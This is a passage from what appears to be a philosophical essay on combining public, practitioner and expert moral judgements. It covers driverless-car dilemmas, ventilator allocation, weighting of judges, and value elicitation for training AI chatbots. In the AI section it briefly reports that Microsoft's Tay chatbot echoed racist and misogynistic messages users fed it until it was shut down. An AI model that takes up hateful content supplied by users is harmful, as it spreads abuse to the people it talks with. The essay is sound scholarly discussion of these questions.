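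Savulescu and colleagues would reject the preference for women, however popular it was, because none of the theories supports it. A person behind the veil of ignorance would want the same chance whether she turned out to be a woman or a man, and a utilitarian has no reason to think that women's lives generally contain more well-being than men's.

Age is a harder case. Utilitarians favour the young because they usually have more life ahead of them, and people behind the veil would probably agree when the difference is large. But when participants in the Lifeboat study had to choose between a baby who would live 40 years and one who would live 41, most preferred to toss a coin. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might save a ten-year-old rather than an eighty-year-old, but treat a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old equally.

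Participants in the same study always favoured the non-disabled baby, even when the other baby's disability was mild. Utilitarians should agree only if disabled people's lives go worse. Evidence suggests that most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled, and disabled people often report being highly satisfied with their lives. So the public's preference may rest on a factual mistake. Savulescu and colleagues think the preference is more plausible in extreme cases such as permanent unconsciousness, where someone behind the veil of ignorance would strongly prefer to save the version of herself who was conscious.

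The ethics commission of Germany's transport ministry gave a much simpler answer. It strictly prohibited any distinction by personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. A car following this rule could not favour the ten-year-old over the eighty-year-old. Savulescu and colleagues see the rule as Kantian, but the commission didn't conclude that cars should toss a coin. It held that they must not change course to sacrifice uninvolved people. That fits the public's preference for staying on course. Savulescu and colleagues suspect this preference may be only status quo bias, which might also make doctors reluctant to switch off a ventilator.

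### When equal treatment is an option

The Moral Machine made people choose whom to kill, so nobody could answer that the car should ignore sex or age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. Their samples roughly matched the United States and British populations, and 2,352 people passed the attention checks. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to pick one group over the other. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7 per cent of them saved women. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9 per cent of them did so for men and women. They also overwhelmingly chose equal treatment for age and social status. The main exception was when the groups differed in size, where most people still wanted to save more lives.

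Perhaps people liked the third option because, unlike the other two, it didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it in a second study, of 843 Americans, to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. In this study, 92.6 per cent wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7 per cent wanted it to ignore status, but 53.1 per cent would spare people obeying the law over people breaking it. In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans would rather allow a car that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, than one that also considered who they were.

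Savulescu and colleagues thought the Moral Machine's data had largely passed the screening for framing effects, because people who saw pictures answered the same way as people who read descriptions. But both versions forced a choice, so comparing them couldn't show how people would answer if they didn't have to choose. This didn't affect the result for sex, because the comparison with theories ruled out a preference for either sex anyway, but it might change the result for age. If most people want cars to ignore age, the public agrees with the German commission, and the case for saving the young has to rest on utilitarian and contractualist arguments alone.

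Bigman and Gray asked how cars in general should be programmed, which is closer to asking about a principle than about a case, so their results don't completely replace the earlier ones. People sometimes reject a principle but accept instances of it, as they did in the study of rewards for natural talent. Someone who says that cars should treat all ages equally might still be appalled by a car that swerved around an old man and hit a child. Researchers could ask the same person both questions and then have her reconcile her answers.

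### Allocating ventilators

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, hospitals in some countries had too few ventilators. Doctors usually give such equipment to whoever needs it first. Savulescu thinks they find this comfortable because it feels as if nobody has decided anything. But patients with very little chance of surviving may then use machines that could have saved others. Doctors in Italy proposed age limits and met a hostile response. In Britain, where many people believed that age limits would be unlawful, doctors used "frailty" instead. Savulescu regards it as a proxy for a patient's chance of surviving and her expected length and quality of life.

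He and his colleagues proposed a decision procedure that makes the values explicit. In the mandatory first step, doctors consider how much a ventilator would increase each patient's chance of survival and how long she would need it. Ventilating ten patients who would otherwise die saves about two if each has a 20 per cent chance of surviving with treatment, and about eight if each has an 80 per cent chance. If patients need ventilation for two weeks instead of six, three times as many can use the same machine. A health system could then add steps according to its values, such as a lottery, an assessment of expected quality of life, or some priority for the young or for victims of historical injustice.

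Savulescu's team made the first step mandatory because saving the most lives was the strongest relevant preference in the Moral Machine study and seemed the least controversial. But, as Savulescu acknowledges, they didn't try to make the theories and the public's values cohere, so the algorithm isn't a full test of CREP. The team also applied a preference about strangers on a road to patients in a hospital, where a doctor may have made promises to someone already on a ventilator. Their surveys about intensive care partly address this problem. Members of the public preferred to save patients who were more likely to survive, would live longer, were younger or would need the equipment for less time. They also preferred to save non-disabled patients.

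The public was also willing to take a ventilator from a patient with a poor prognosis and give it to one with a better prognosis, which doctors rarely if ever do. An ethicist using NE-RE would probably begin by asking what justified the doctors' reluctance. Someone using CREP would begin with the public's willingness, and would consider the doctors' reluctance only if an expert or one of the guidelines mentioned it. Overlooking the reluctance matters little if it comes from withdrawal aversion, but if it comes from promises that doctors have made to patients, someone using CREP could miss a good reason that practitioners know about and most of the public has never had to consider.

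### Where experts' views can get back in

CREP protects minorities from a prejudiced majority only if the people running it can tell which views are prejudiced. Some of the screening is neutral, such as removing answers from people who misunderstood the question. But Savulescu and colleagues also expect deliberators to exclude some views at this stage because every reasonable theory clearly rejects them. They suggest that the preference for non-disabled people might "perhaps" be excluded too, if disability turns out to be only a difference and not a disadvantage. These exclusions require deliberators to judge the views themselves. It would be better to leave such judgements to the third step, where deliberators have to give reasons that the public can read and dispute.

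When what people say differs from what they do, deciding which should guide policy is also a moral choice. Savulescu and colleagues mention surveys in which fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, whereas over 90 per cent of women who receive the diagnosis do so. They conclude that such surveys are a limited basis for policy. But women who would never end a pregnancy may be less likely to have the test, so the two figures may describe different groups of women. When people praised cars that save the most lives but preferred to buy cars that protect their own families, Savulescu and colleagues sided with the stated view. That seems right, since the buyers were trying to benefit from other people's sacrifices, but it means that behaviour is not always the better guide.

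The choice of theories matters even more. Utilitarianism and contractualism count as two sources of support for saving more lives, but the two are similar in practice. People choosing from behind a veil of ignorance mostly want the best odds, and a psychological study cited by Savulescu and colleagues found that their choices often closely match utilitarian ones. Agreement between two similar theories adds less support than agreement between two that usually conflict. If the deliberators had used Kantian ethics, strict egalitarianism and utilitarianism instead, the preference for saving more lives would have lost by two to one.

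Deliberators can also add theories until one fits the public's preference. Savulescu considers whether to save a 35-year-old or a 50-year-old when either would live for another twenty years. The public strongly favours the younger patient. Utilitarianism gives no reason to, since the benefit is the same, so he appeals to desert, arguing that the younger patient has had less life and deserves more. Harris would treat the two equally, because he thinks everyone has an equal claim until they have had a "fair innings" of about seventy years. Both arguments are reasonable, but it is easier to find a theory that supports a popular preference if the search starts after the survey results come in. Bigman and Gray registered in advance the grounds on which they would exclude participants. Deliberators could likewise register their theories and their grounds for rejecting a preference, using a list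 drawn up by people who disagree with each other.

Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no set method for cases in which some theories support a widespread intuition and others conflict with it. They suggest that deliberators could give more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views. But then a popular preference counts twice, once as an intuition and again by strengthening the theories that agree with it, and the majority may decide the very questions on which thoughtful people are most divided. That might be acceptable if the public is entitled to decide those questions, but it is harder to defend as a way of finding out what is right.

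### Does consulting the public make a policy legitimate?

Savulescu and colleagues argue that in a liberal democracy, a policy's legitimacy depends on the public having a role in shaping it. People can have that role by electing legislators, so an unpopular law may still be legitimate. But when a government is choosing between policies, they think public preference for one is at least some reason to choose it. There is also a practical reason to consider public preferences, since participants in the car survey said they would be less likely to buy a driverless car if the government required it to save the most lives.

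Alice Baderin defends using lay people's judgements as evidence, but she is much more critical of this second kind of argument. Her doctoral thesis, *Political Theory, Public Opinion and Real Politics* (2013), describes an approach she calls democratic restraint, in which a political theorist compares a theory with evidence about public opinion, changes it where the public disagrees, and claims that the new version is more legitimate. For example, a theorist who had left desert out of a theory of justice might add it because surveys show that most people think hard workers deserve more.

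Baderin thinks that including public opinion in a theory is more ambitious than ordinary political theory, even though it looks modest. A theorist who argues for heavy inheritance taxes is only one citizen trying to persuade others, and if they vote against her, she has no complaint about the procedure. If she says that her theory already includes what the public thinks, she is claiming some authority to speak for them. Baderin uses the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between what we ought to do and what we ought to do when we disagree about that. Philosophers can propose answers to both questions, such as majority voting for the second. But a theorist who settles a particular disagreement herself, by combining a survey with her own reasoning, has begun to do work that belongs to democratic politics.

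Baderin also asks what conception of legitimacy could support this approach. People care about how authorities make decisions as well as what they decide, and answering a survey isn't taking part in a decision. Someone who spent ten minutes on the Moral Machine didn't vote on a traffic law or authorise anyone to act on her answers. In a later article, *Political theory and public opinion* (2016), Baderin recommends that theorists see themselves as "democratic underlabourers" instead.

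Baderin criticises political theorists, and CREP is a procedure for making policy, so her criticism applies to it only in part. Savulescu and colleagues say that the result remains subject to the will of the people. If an elected government appoints the deliberators and parliament votes on their recommendation, the policy gets its legitimacy from the election and the vote. But Savulescu and colleagues also describe the deliberators as expert representatives "of and for the public", and say that a preference gains legitimacy by fitting more theories. Baderin's objection applies to those claims. Fitting several theories may make a policy easier to justify to people with different moral views, but it doesn't mean that they have agreed to the policy.

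Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026), in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare CREP with referendums, using the example of whether a health system should consider patients' responsibility for their own illness when it allocates scarce treatment. They argue that a referendum often produces a coarse answer that hides people's reasons, and that it risks the tyranny of the majority. A voter asked whether smokers should have lower priority for lung transplants can only say yes or no, but in a survey or a citizens' jury she could say that it depends on whether the smoker has quit or became addicted as a teenager. Tsiakiri and colleagues conclude that CREP can give a policy stronger "substantive" legitimacy because it uses people's reasons, filters out bias and takes account of disagreement.

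These are advantages if the aim is a good policy, but they don't show that CREP gives people the say they are entitled to. In a referendum, a voter with a bad reason or no reason counts as much as anyone else, and no panel can discard her vote because it considers her biased.

Adding citizens' juries only partly solves the problem. *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation* (2026) argues that most deliberative forums are too small to show reliably what the majority would accept after deliberating, and that their members' consent doesn't amount to public consent. A citizens' assembly in British Columbia deliberated for 11 months and recommended a new electoral system, but the proposal failed in a later referendum.

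A government could still use both procedures, running CREP first to discover the conditions people care about and remove options that no reasonable theory supports, then putting the remaining options to parliament or a referendum. On driverless cars, for example, voters might choose between a rule that ignores age and one that considers large age differences, with the arguments for each presented to them. If voters chose the rule the deliberators thought worse, the deliberators could publish their reasons and try to change people's minds, but could not claim that the public had already approved the other rule in a survey.

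## How should conflicting judgements be weighted?

An experienced nurse thinks it is worse to switch off a ventilator than never to start it. Three relatives of former patients, who have learned the same facts and thought about the same case, see no difference. An ethicist would side with the relatives if she went with the majority, and with the nurse if she deferred to experience. There is a mathematically correct way to choose between them, but it requires knowing how often each of them is right.

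### The best weights if reliability were known

Suppose, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, that the question has two possible answers and that people's errors are independent. Suppose also that both answers seem equally likely beforehand and that some people are better judges than others. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, worked out how to give such a group the best chance of being right. Each person's vote should have a weight of

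log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that she is right. The side with the greater total weight wins.

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds that the person is right. Odds from independent judges multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the ethicist can add up weights as she would votes.

| Chance of being right | Odds | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 to 1 | −0.41 |
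| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 2.33 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |

If the nurse is right 80 per cent of the time and each relative 60 per cent, the nurse's odds are 4 to 1 and the three relatives' combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1. The ethicist should side with the nurse, although the nurse's answer is only 54 per cent likely to be correct. A fourth relative who agreed with the other three would raise their odds to about 5.1 to 1 and reverse the decision. If the nurse is right only 70 per cent of the time, she outweighs two relatives but not three.

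Someone who is right only as often as a coin flip gets no weight, and someone who is right less often gets a negative weight, because her verdict is a reason to believe the opposite.

The theorem gives little support for asking only the best judges. Shapley and Grofman describe a group in which two people are right 90 per cent of the time and three are right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than either of the two best judges alone. With suitable weights the group reaches 92.7 per cent, because the two best judges decide when they agree, and the majority of the other three breaks the tie when they don't. So even if practitioners are much wiser than lay people, lay people's judgements can still improve the result.

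When members of a group tend to make the same mistakes, Shapley and Grofman suggest treating the group as a single judge whose weight depends on how reliable its collective verdict is. Suppose a group of forty nurses reaches the right verdict 72 per cent of the time and a group of a thousand citizens does so 74 per cent of the time. If they disagree, and the two groups' errors are independent of each other, the citizens have about a 53 per cent chance of being right. The difference in group size doesn't change that probability.

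### Nobody has an answer key

Shapley and Grofman expect readers to object that nobody can measure a judge's competence. They reply that one can sometimes check a person's track record, for example if she takes multiple-choice exams or predicts the price of gold. But an examiner has a list of correct answers, whereas the ethicist has only the moral judgements she is trying to weigh. If she marks the nurse wrong for rejecting the equivalence thesis, the nurse will get a low weight for disagreeing with the ethicist.

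They also suggest that judges could rate each other, but these ratings may only identify the judges who share their colleagues' views. Another of their suggestions is to define the correct answer as the one most people in a very large population would choose. This makes p measurable, but p then measures how typical a person's views are. In 1987, someone who saw nothing wrong with gay relationships disagreed with most of the British public. If she also disagreed with the majority on most similar questions, she would get a negative weight, and her approval would count as evidence that such relationships were wrong.

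Sarah McGrath argues that nobody can currently identify moral experts. Sherman's *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (2014) describes her two reasons: there is no independent and uncontroversial check on who gets moral questions right, and philosophers' long study of these questions hasn't led them to agree. McGrath allows that moral experts may exist, and that some of us may be experts without being able to tell.

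The philosopher Michael Cholbi has raised a similar problem about moral experts' credentials, which is that people who need moral advice usually don't know enough to tell good advice from bad. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) argues that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, the ethicist would have to settle which theory is best before she could recognise an expert, and by then she would hardly need one.

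Philosophers are more optimistic about themselves. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a study of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, but they disagreed about what philosophers' moral expertise consists of. They were also partly assessing their own qualifications.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

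The best reply to McGrath may come from statistics. *Beyond Condorcet*, by Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues, shows how to estimate people's reliability from their past votes without knowing any of the right answers. Researchers start with a rough guess about each person's reliability and use it to calculate which answer to each question is probably correct. They then revise their estimate of each person's reliability according to how often she gave those answers, and repeat both steps until the figures stop changing. In simulations with a large enough record of votes, the method was almost perfectly accurate in conditions where a simple majority was right only about 70 per cent of the time.

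An ethicist could ask nurses and relatives about a hundred cases and see whose answers agree most with one another. This works because two nurses who usually find the right answer will agree more often than two people who are guessing.

But people also agree because they share a prejudice. The method treats errors as independent, so if most participants share a bias, it will give them high weights and give low weights to anyone without that bias. It also assumes that a person is equally reliable on every question in the field, which a nurse probably isn't.

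Votes alone also can't show which of two opposite answers is right. Any pattern of votes would be just as likely if every correct answer were reversed and each voter were wrong as often as they had seemed to be right. Baharad and colleagues rule out this reversed case by assuming that a unanimous verdict is more likely to be right than wrong. That is reasonable for many medical or financial decisions, but in ethics it comes close to assuming that people's shared moral judgements are evidence of the truth, which is what the ethicist wanted to find out.

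### Signs of a better judge

Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, argues that people can recognise better moral judges without checking their answers. Someone deciding how much to give to charity will often gather information, consider similar cases, ask herself whether self-interest is influencing her, and talk to people she respects, because she expects this to make her future self a more reliable judge than she is now. Lohmar argues that moral philosophers have done the same kind of preparation for longer, and have also studied logic and moral theories and had colleagues criticise their work. If preparation would make her more reliable, it should have made them more reliable too.

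Lohmar's argument is a convincing reason to think that moral reliability has some visible signs, but it applies to both practitioners and patients. If an average person worked on a ward for ten years, then had hundreds of conversations with frightened families, then saw what happens after a ventilator stops, she would probably judge ventilator cases better after each step. A month as a patient might also help. So the argument suggests that several groups have an advantage over someone with no preparation, but it doesn't show whose is largest.

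The ethicist could still look for more specific signs of reliable judgement, such as consistency, knowledge of the facts and the absence of a personal interest. But a consistent verdict may be wrong, and knowledge of the facts doesn't distinguish the nurse from these relatives, who have learned the same ones.

A personal interest can be a reason to give someone's moral judgement less weight, even when there is no independent way to check whether the judgement is correct. McGrath accepts that abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade distorted their opponents' moral judgement. Financial interests distort people's judgement about many other things, and there is no obvious reason why ethics should be an exception. McGrath doubts that any current controversy is so one-sided, but Sherman tentatively argues that the disputes about same-sex marriage and the equality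 of women are.

From these signs, the ethicist might conclude that the nurse is a better judge than the relatives. But she can't use the signs to work out whether the nurse is right 70 or 80 per cent of the time, and when three relatives disagree with the nurse, the decision depends on that figure.

A wrong guess about reliability can also do more harm than a correct guess does good. Take an invented panel of two nurses and three relatives, in which each relative is right 60 per cent of the time:

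| True reliability of each nurse | Simple majority is right | Two nurses who agree overrule the relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| 55% | 64.8% | 62.3% |

If the nurses are right 70 per cent of the time, the best rule is to let them overrule all three relatives whenever the nurses agree with each other, which makes the panel slightly more accurate than a simple majority would. If the ethicist uses that rule but the nurses are right only 55 per cent of the time, the panel loses about twice as much accuracy as it would have gained. Shapley and Grofman say simple majority rule may be close to the best rule, especially in large groups.

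### Leaving judgements out

The ethicist could exclude judgements she has specific reason to distrust and give the rest equal weight. For example, if a doctor owns shares in a ventilator company, the ethicist can leave out his view on how long patients should stay on ventilators without estimating how much the shares have influenced him.

In theory this wastes information, since anyone who does better than chance deserves some weight. But if the ethicist can't tell whether a person is right 55 or 65 per cent of the time, she loses little by using a cruder method. She should still exclude particular judgements instead of particular people, since the doctor with shares may still judge well whether nurses should lie to patients.

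Excluding a judgement because of its content is different. Suppose a respondent has thought about the question for a long time and still believes that hospitals should give priority to members of his own race. The ethicist can reject his view because it conflicts with the principle of treating like cases alike, which supports much of everyone's moral outlook, including his own. But this, like CREP's screening, is already moral reasoning, and she should present it as such.

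An ethicist can also be wrong about why someone holds a view. If she dismisses a nurse's reluctance to switch off a ventilator as status quo bias, the nurse may have a good answer but no chance to give it. It would be fairer to put the objection to the nurse first. The nurse might then reject the judgement herself, or teach the ethicist a good reason for keeping it.

### Equal standing

Guy Kahane, one of the philosophers behind CREP, has argued that the public's judgements, if they are properly considered, deserve the same weight as a philosopher's. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* agrees. It holds that justification comes from reflective equilibrium, and that moral theory, philosophers' intuitions and public values are all material for it, not separate sources of justification. The same reasoning seems to apply to practitioners. Once the nurse and the relatives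 have thought the case through, the ethicist would have to either accommodate each person's judgement or explain why it is mistaken.

This doesn't mean following the majority. In a Gallup poll, a large majority of Americans said that human cloning was wrong. Sherman tentatively sees nothing inherently wrong with it, but he shows that if he treated everyone as equally reliable and simply counted opinions, he would have to become highly confident that it is. If he counted people all over the world, he suspects he would also have to become less certain that women should be treated as men's equals.

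In reflective equilibrium, the number of people who hold a judgement matters less than how well they have examined it. The ethicist should therefore require stronger reasons to reject a judgement that people have tested against objections than one they gave in thirty seconds. For example, researchers asked a sample of the British public to rate how relevant 30 features, including age, career and criminal history, were in deciding who should get a ventilator. The researchers took no particular steps to obtain considered judgements, so an ethicist can reject those answers more readily than answers from people who had spent days on the question.

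Experience still counts in a limited way. People are more likely to have thought carefully about situations they know well, so the ethicist can treat familiarity as a sign that someone may have reflected on a situation, and then ask them whether they have.

The ethicist can also help people reach considered judgements. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls, in which participants answer a survey, read arguments for and against several policies, discuss them in moderated small groups over a long weekend, and then answer the survey again. Afterwards, they are better informed and their views no longer fluctuate at random. However, a nurse who works weekends or a man caring for his wife may be unable to attend, and their absence would bias the result. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work on the abolition of slavery suggests this could be a serious problem, since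 she found that people find it very hard to avoid bias when they reason without hearing from those in other social positions.

Someone might accept equal standing but use public opinion to break ties between equally good arguments. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* objects that this could count the public's values twice, because they have already influenced the arguments. It also asks why public opinion should matter at that point. If the reason is democracy, it seems strange to consult the public only when the ethicist has no view of her own.

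### Dividing the work

Groups who are good at different things can be given weight on different questions. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) distinguishes two kinds of moral expert. A strong expert knows which moral position is correct and reliably draws the right conclusions from it. A weak expert knows several positions that might be correct and can reliably work out what follows from each. Other writers, including Norbert Steinkamp, Bert Gordijn and Henk ten Have, have drawn similar distinctions under different names.

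Mintz-Woo claims only weak expertise for moral philosophers. Anyone can check whether a conclusion follows from a theory without knowing whether the theory is true, so weak expertise largely avoids McGrath's problem. He cites research by Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez in which studying philosophy predicted stronger reasoning skills. He accepts that philosophers may be as biased as other people when they judge cases, but doubts that such bias makes them worse at drawing inferences.

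This suggests giving each group the work it does best. Nurses and doctors would describe the facts and the details that might matter morally, such as what staff told the family on the first day. Lay people would judge cases that included those details. Ethicists would work out which principles fit these judgements and what else those principles imply.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve used survey answers in roughly this way. In one of their cases, Jack has an equal chance of becoming slightly impaired or very severely impaired, and he must choose one of two drugs before he knows which. One drug would restore him to full health if his impairment is slight, and the other would reduce a very severe impairment to a severe one. The studies they draw on suggest that people are indifferent between the two drugs. In the second case, half of a group will become slightly impaired and the other half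 very severely impaired, and only one half can be given the drug that would help them. People strongly tend to favour the half who will be worse off.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that this change of judgement supports egalitarianism, the view that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. In the first case, there is nobody else Jack could be worse off than. Prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off a person is in absolute terms, can't explain the change. The philosophers could draw this inference without being better than the public at judging either case.

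The division is less clear on a hospital ward. A nurse who says that the team "dragged things out" is both describing what happened and judging it. It would be strange to rely on her description and ignore her verdict. The ethicist can use both if she records them separately and asks the nurse which facts the verdict depends on.

The ethicist does the final weighing in NE-RE, as does the philosopher in Avner de-Shalit's method of discussing political questions with members of the public. Mintz-Woo would instead have philosophers publish the implications of different moral theories and let each member of the public weigh them against her own values. He worries that a philosopher might otherwise dismiss a good idea because someone expressed it badly. He also thinks people can compare theories fairly only when they know what each one implies. For example, a citizen might reject the equivalence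 thesis because of one awkward implication without realising that the alternatives share it.

This is attractive for a person deciding what to believe, and Mintz-Woo intends it for that, not for making policy. But a hospital needs one rule about ventilators, and weak expertise doesn't settle which one if the nurse and the relatives all understand the arguments and still disagree. An ethicist can still improve the choice by how she presents it. Mintz-Woo thinks the only philosopher on a commission may do better to explain several moral positions and where they agree. If other members represent different positions, she can reasonably argue for her own.

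### What a weight would measure

A person can be reliable about ethics only if there is something for her to be right about. Moral realism, as Prabhpal Singh defines it, holds that some moral judgements are true regardless of anyone's attitudes or opinions. If realism is correct, the nurse's judgement is evidence about a moral fact, and its weight should depend on how likely she is to be right.

If moral truth is independent of us, we would expect some people to be better than others at finding it. Yet people who defer to an oncologist about tumours are often uneasy about deferring to anyone about right and wrong. McGrath developed this problem in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the unease by comparing it to how we feel about deferring to someone no more reliable than ourselves. A realist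 could accept this explanation and add that some people may be more reliable even though the rest of us can't identify them.

Constructivists think that moral truth depends on what people do or would agree to under suitable conditions. On this view, a person's judgement can help to make a principle right, and its weight depends on her standing in the agreement, which doesn't increase with skill. The nurse has to carry out a rule about ventilators, patients live or die under it, and other citizens pay for the care, so they all seem to have an equal claim to settle it. Nurses might have a special claim to settle norms that affect only each other, such as who should cover a colleague's shift, but withdrawing treatment affects other people too.

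On some versions of constructivism, adding up weights makes no sense. T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. One patient with a serious objection could then defeat a rule that thousands of people were happy with.

Reliability can still matter to a constructivist. If the right principle is the one people would accept when informed and impartial, their present judgements are only evidence of what they would accept. A nurse who has explained ventilators to hundreds of families may be good at predicting what people will think once they understand the facts. Her judgement would then deserve extra weight as evidence of what people would accept, though her own acceptance would count no more than anyone else's.

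A constructivist's reason for giving citizens equal standing is that what people would agree to is part of what makes a policy right. This is also different from a legitimacy reason, because a realist can think that citizens are entitled to vote on a ventilator policy while denying that the vote affects what is right.

An ethicist who can't decide between realism and constructivism may still treat the nurse and the relatives in much the same way. If realism is right, she doesn't know their reliability well enough to justify precise unequal weights, and if constructivism is right, she has no obvious reason to give them unequal standing. The choice between the two views matters more when almost everyone agrees. A realist can say that the three-quarters of British people who disapproved of gay relationships in 1987 were simply wrong. A constructivist who wants to say the same has to show that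 they would have agreed to something else if they had known more and had given gay people an equal place in the agreement.

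## Whose moral judgements should guide the design of AI systems?

Suppose the daughter in the ventilator case goes home and asks a chatbot whether she should let the doctors switch off her father's ventilator. The chatbot might ask what her father wanted, tell her that withdrawing and withholding treatment are ethically equivalent, or decline to give an opinion. The company that built the chatbot has influenced which of these it does, even if nobody there considered this kind of case.

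Developers do this mainly by further training a language model that has already learned to predict text, using people's ratings of its answers or a set of written principles. Collecting moral judgements or values for this purpose is called value elicitation. Like the ethicist, developers must choose whom to ask, what to ask for, and how to combine conflicting answers.

Mistakes may matter more in a chatbot than in a hospital, because a chatbot that gives the daughter bad advice will probably give much the same advice to everyone who asks a similar question. Nurses don't all make the same mistakes, so a family that gets bad advice from one may get better advice from another.

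### Ethicists, Twitter users and a public constitution

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson designed GenEth, a system that relied on professional ethicists. For particular cases, they indicated how far each possible action satisfied or violated certain duties, and which action was better. A machine-learning program then searched for a general principle that fitted the ethicists' verdicts. The Andersons followed the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people were the data of ethics.

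Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object that ethicists often disagree and that their intuitions don't differ markedly from ordinary people's. They add that a developer who knew the correct principles well enough to check the ethicists' verdicts wouldn't need the ethicists. The experiments on order and framing support the first objection. The second is less convincing because someone still has to choose the principles. Kim and colleagues propose generalisation, utility maximisation and respect for autonomy, and would use observation only to find out whether an action meets them. Other philosophers might well have chosen different ones.

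Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it. When people sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied with similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. Tay shows why developers need to screen what people contribute.

In 2023, Anthropic tried a more orderly way of using the public's views. In its existing method, Constitutional AI, a language model compares possible answers using a short list of principles, and the comparisons are used for training. For Collective Constitutional AI, members of the American public supplied the principles by submitting statements on Polis, an online discussion platform, and voting on each other's. The researchers looked for statements with broad support among groups that otherwise disagreed.

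Statements that almost everyone supports tend to be vague. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, list examples such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". One resulting principle was to choose the response with the most good qualities. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, point out that applying such a principle can require a moral judgement. The language model had to determine which qualities were good, even though the public had chosen the wording.

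### Letting participants decide which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues designed Moral Graph Elicitation to get more specific answers from lay people without treating them all as equally wise. They recruited 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and the third is about the weapons that rioters used on 6 January 2021. The process then had five steps:

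1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and what she herself paid attention to when she made similar choices.
2. The chatbot turned her answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to. It was meant to leave out anything merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs one that is open, but what she values is a place where they can talk intimately.
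3. Software merged cards that expressed the same value.
4. GPT-4 wrote short stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers linked the two values.
5. The researchers ranked the linked values with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages.

PageRank can put a value first even if few people voted for it directly. Suppose a chatbot could respond to the daughter by explaining the prognosis (A), by asking what her father wanted when he was admitted (B), or by helping her work out what he would want after three weeks on the machine (C). Forty of fifty participants judge B wiser than A, and six of ten judge C wiser than B. B therefore has 40 direct votes and C has 6. But PageRank passes most of each value's score to the value judged wiser, so C receives most of what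 B gained from A. With the algorithm's usual settings, A scores 0.18, B scores 0.34 and C scores 0.47.

This could solve the problem of finding experts, because nobody has to decide in advance that nurses or former patients are wiser. If someone's experience has taught her something, she can put it on a card, and people without that experience can recognise it as an improvement. They also read a story that gives the reasoning, so they don't have to take her word for it.

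#### What the trial found

The participants produced 85 distinct values and 100 links between them, and 97 per cent of participants ended up with a values card. The researchers later showed participants where their value stood in relation to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought its position was fair. Three-quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. Participants also rated the process more highly than two other groups, of 300 people each, rated discussions on Polis.

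To test whether values held by people with relevant experience ranked highest, the researchers looked for conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. They found 60, which had produced 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 conversations (22 per cent). As the researchers included more participants' comparisons, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking, but it fell slightly when they counted direct votes.

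This evidence is encouraging but very limited, because it concerns one value and one question. Most of the women with relevant experience expressed other values, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't trace what happened to those. Respect for a person's informed choice is also a popular idea in the United States, so this value might have risen even if no woman with experience had proposed it. A better test would follow many values through the ranking and check whether those from people with experience rose further than equally common values from everyone else.

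The process also depends on a majority at every link. If British participants in 1987 had read a story about a man who came to disapprove of gay relationships, most of them might have said that he had grown wiser. PageRank would then have ranked the prejudice at the top. Someone with unusual experience can show other people a better value, but it will rise in the ranking only if most of them recognise it as better.

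GPT-4's stories are another weakness. The researchers instructed it to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by showing half of the participants a story in which the same person moves in the opposite direction. If most people in both groups approved of the change they read about, the links would reflect the persuasiveness of the stories more than anyone's judgement about values.

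#### A verdict that disappears

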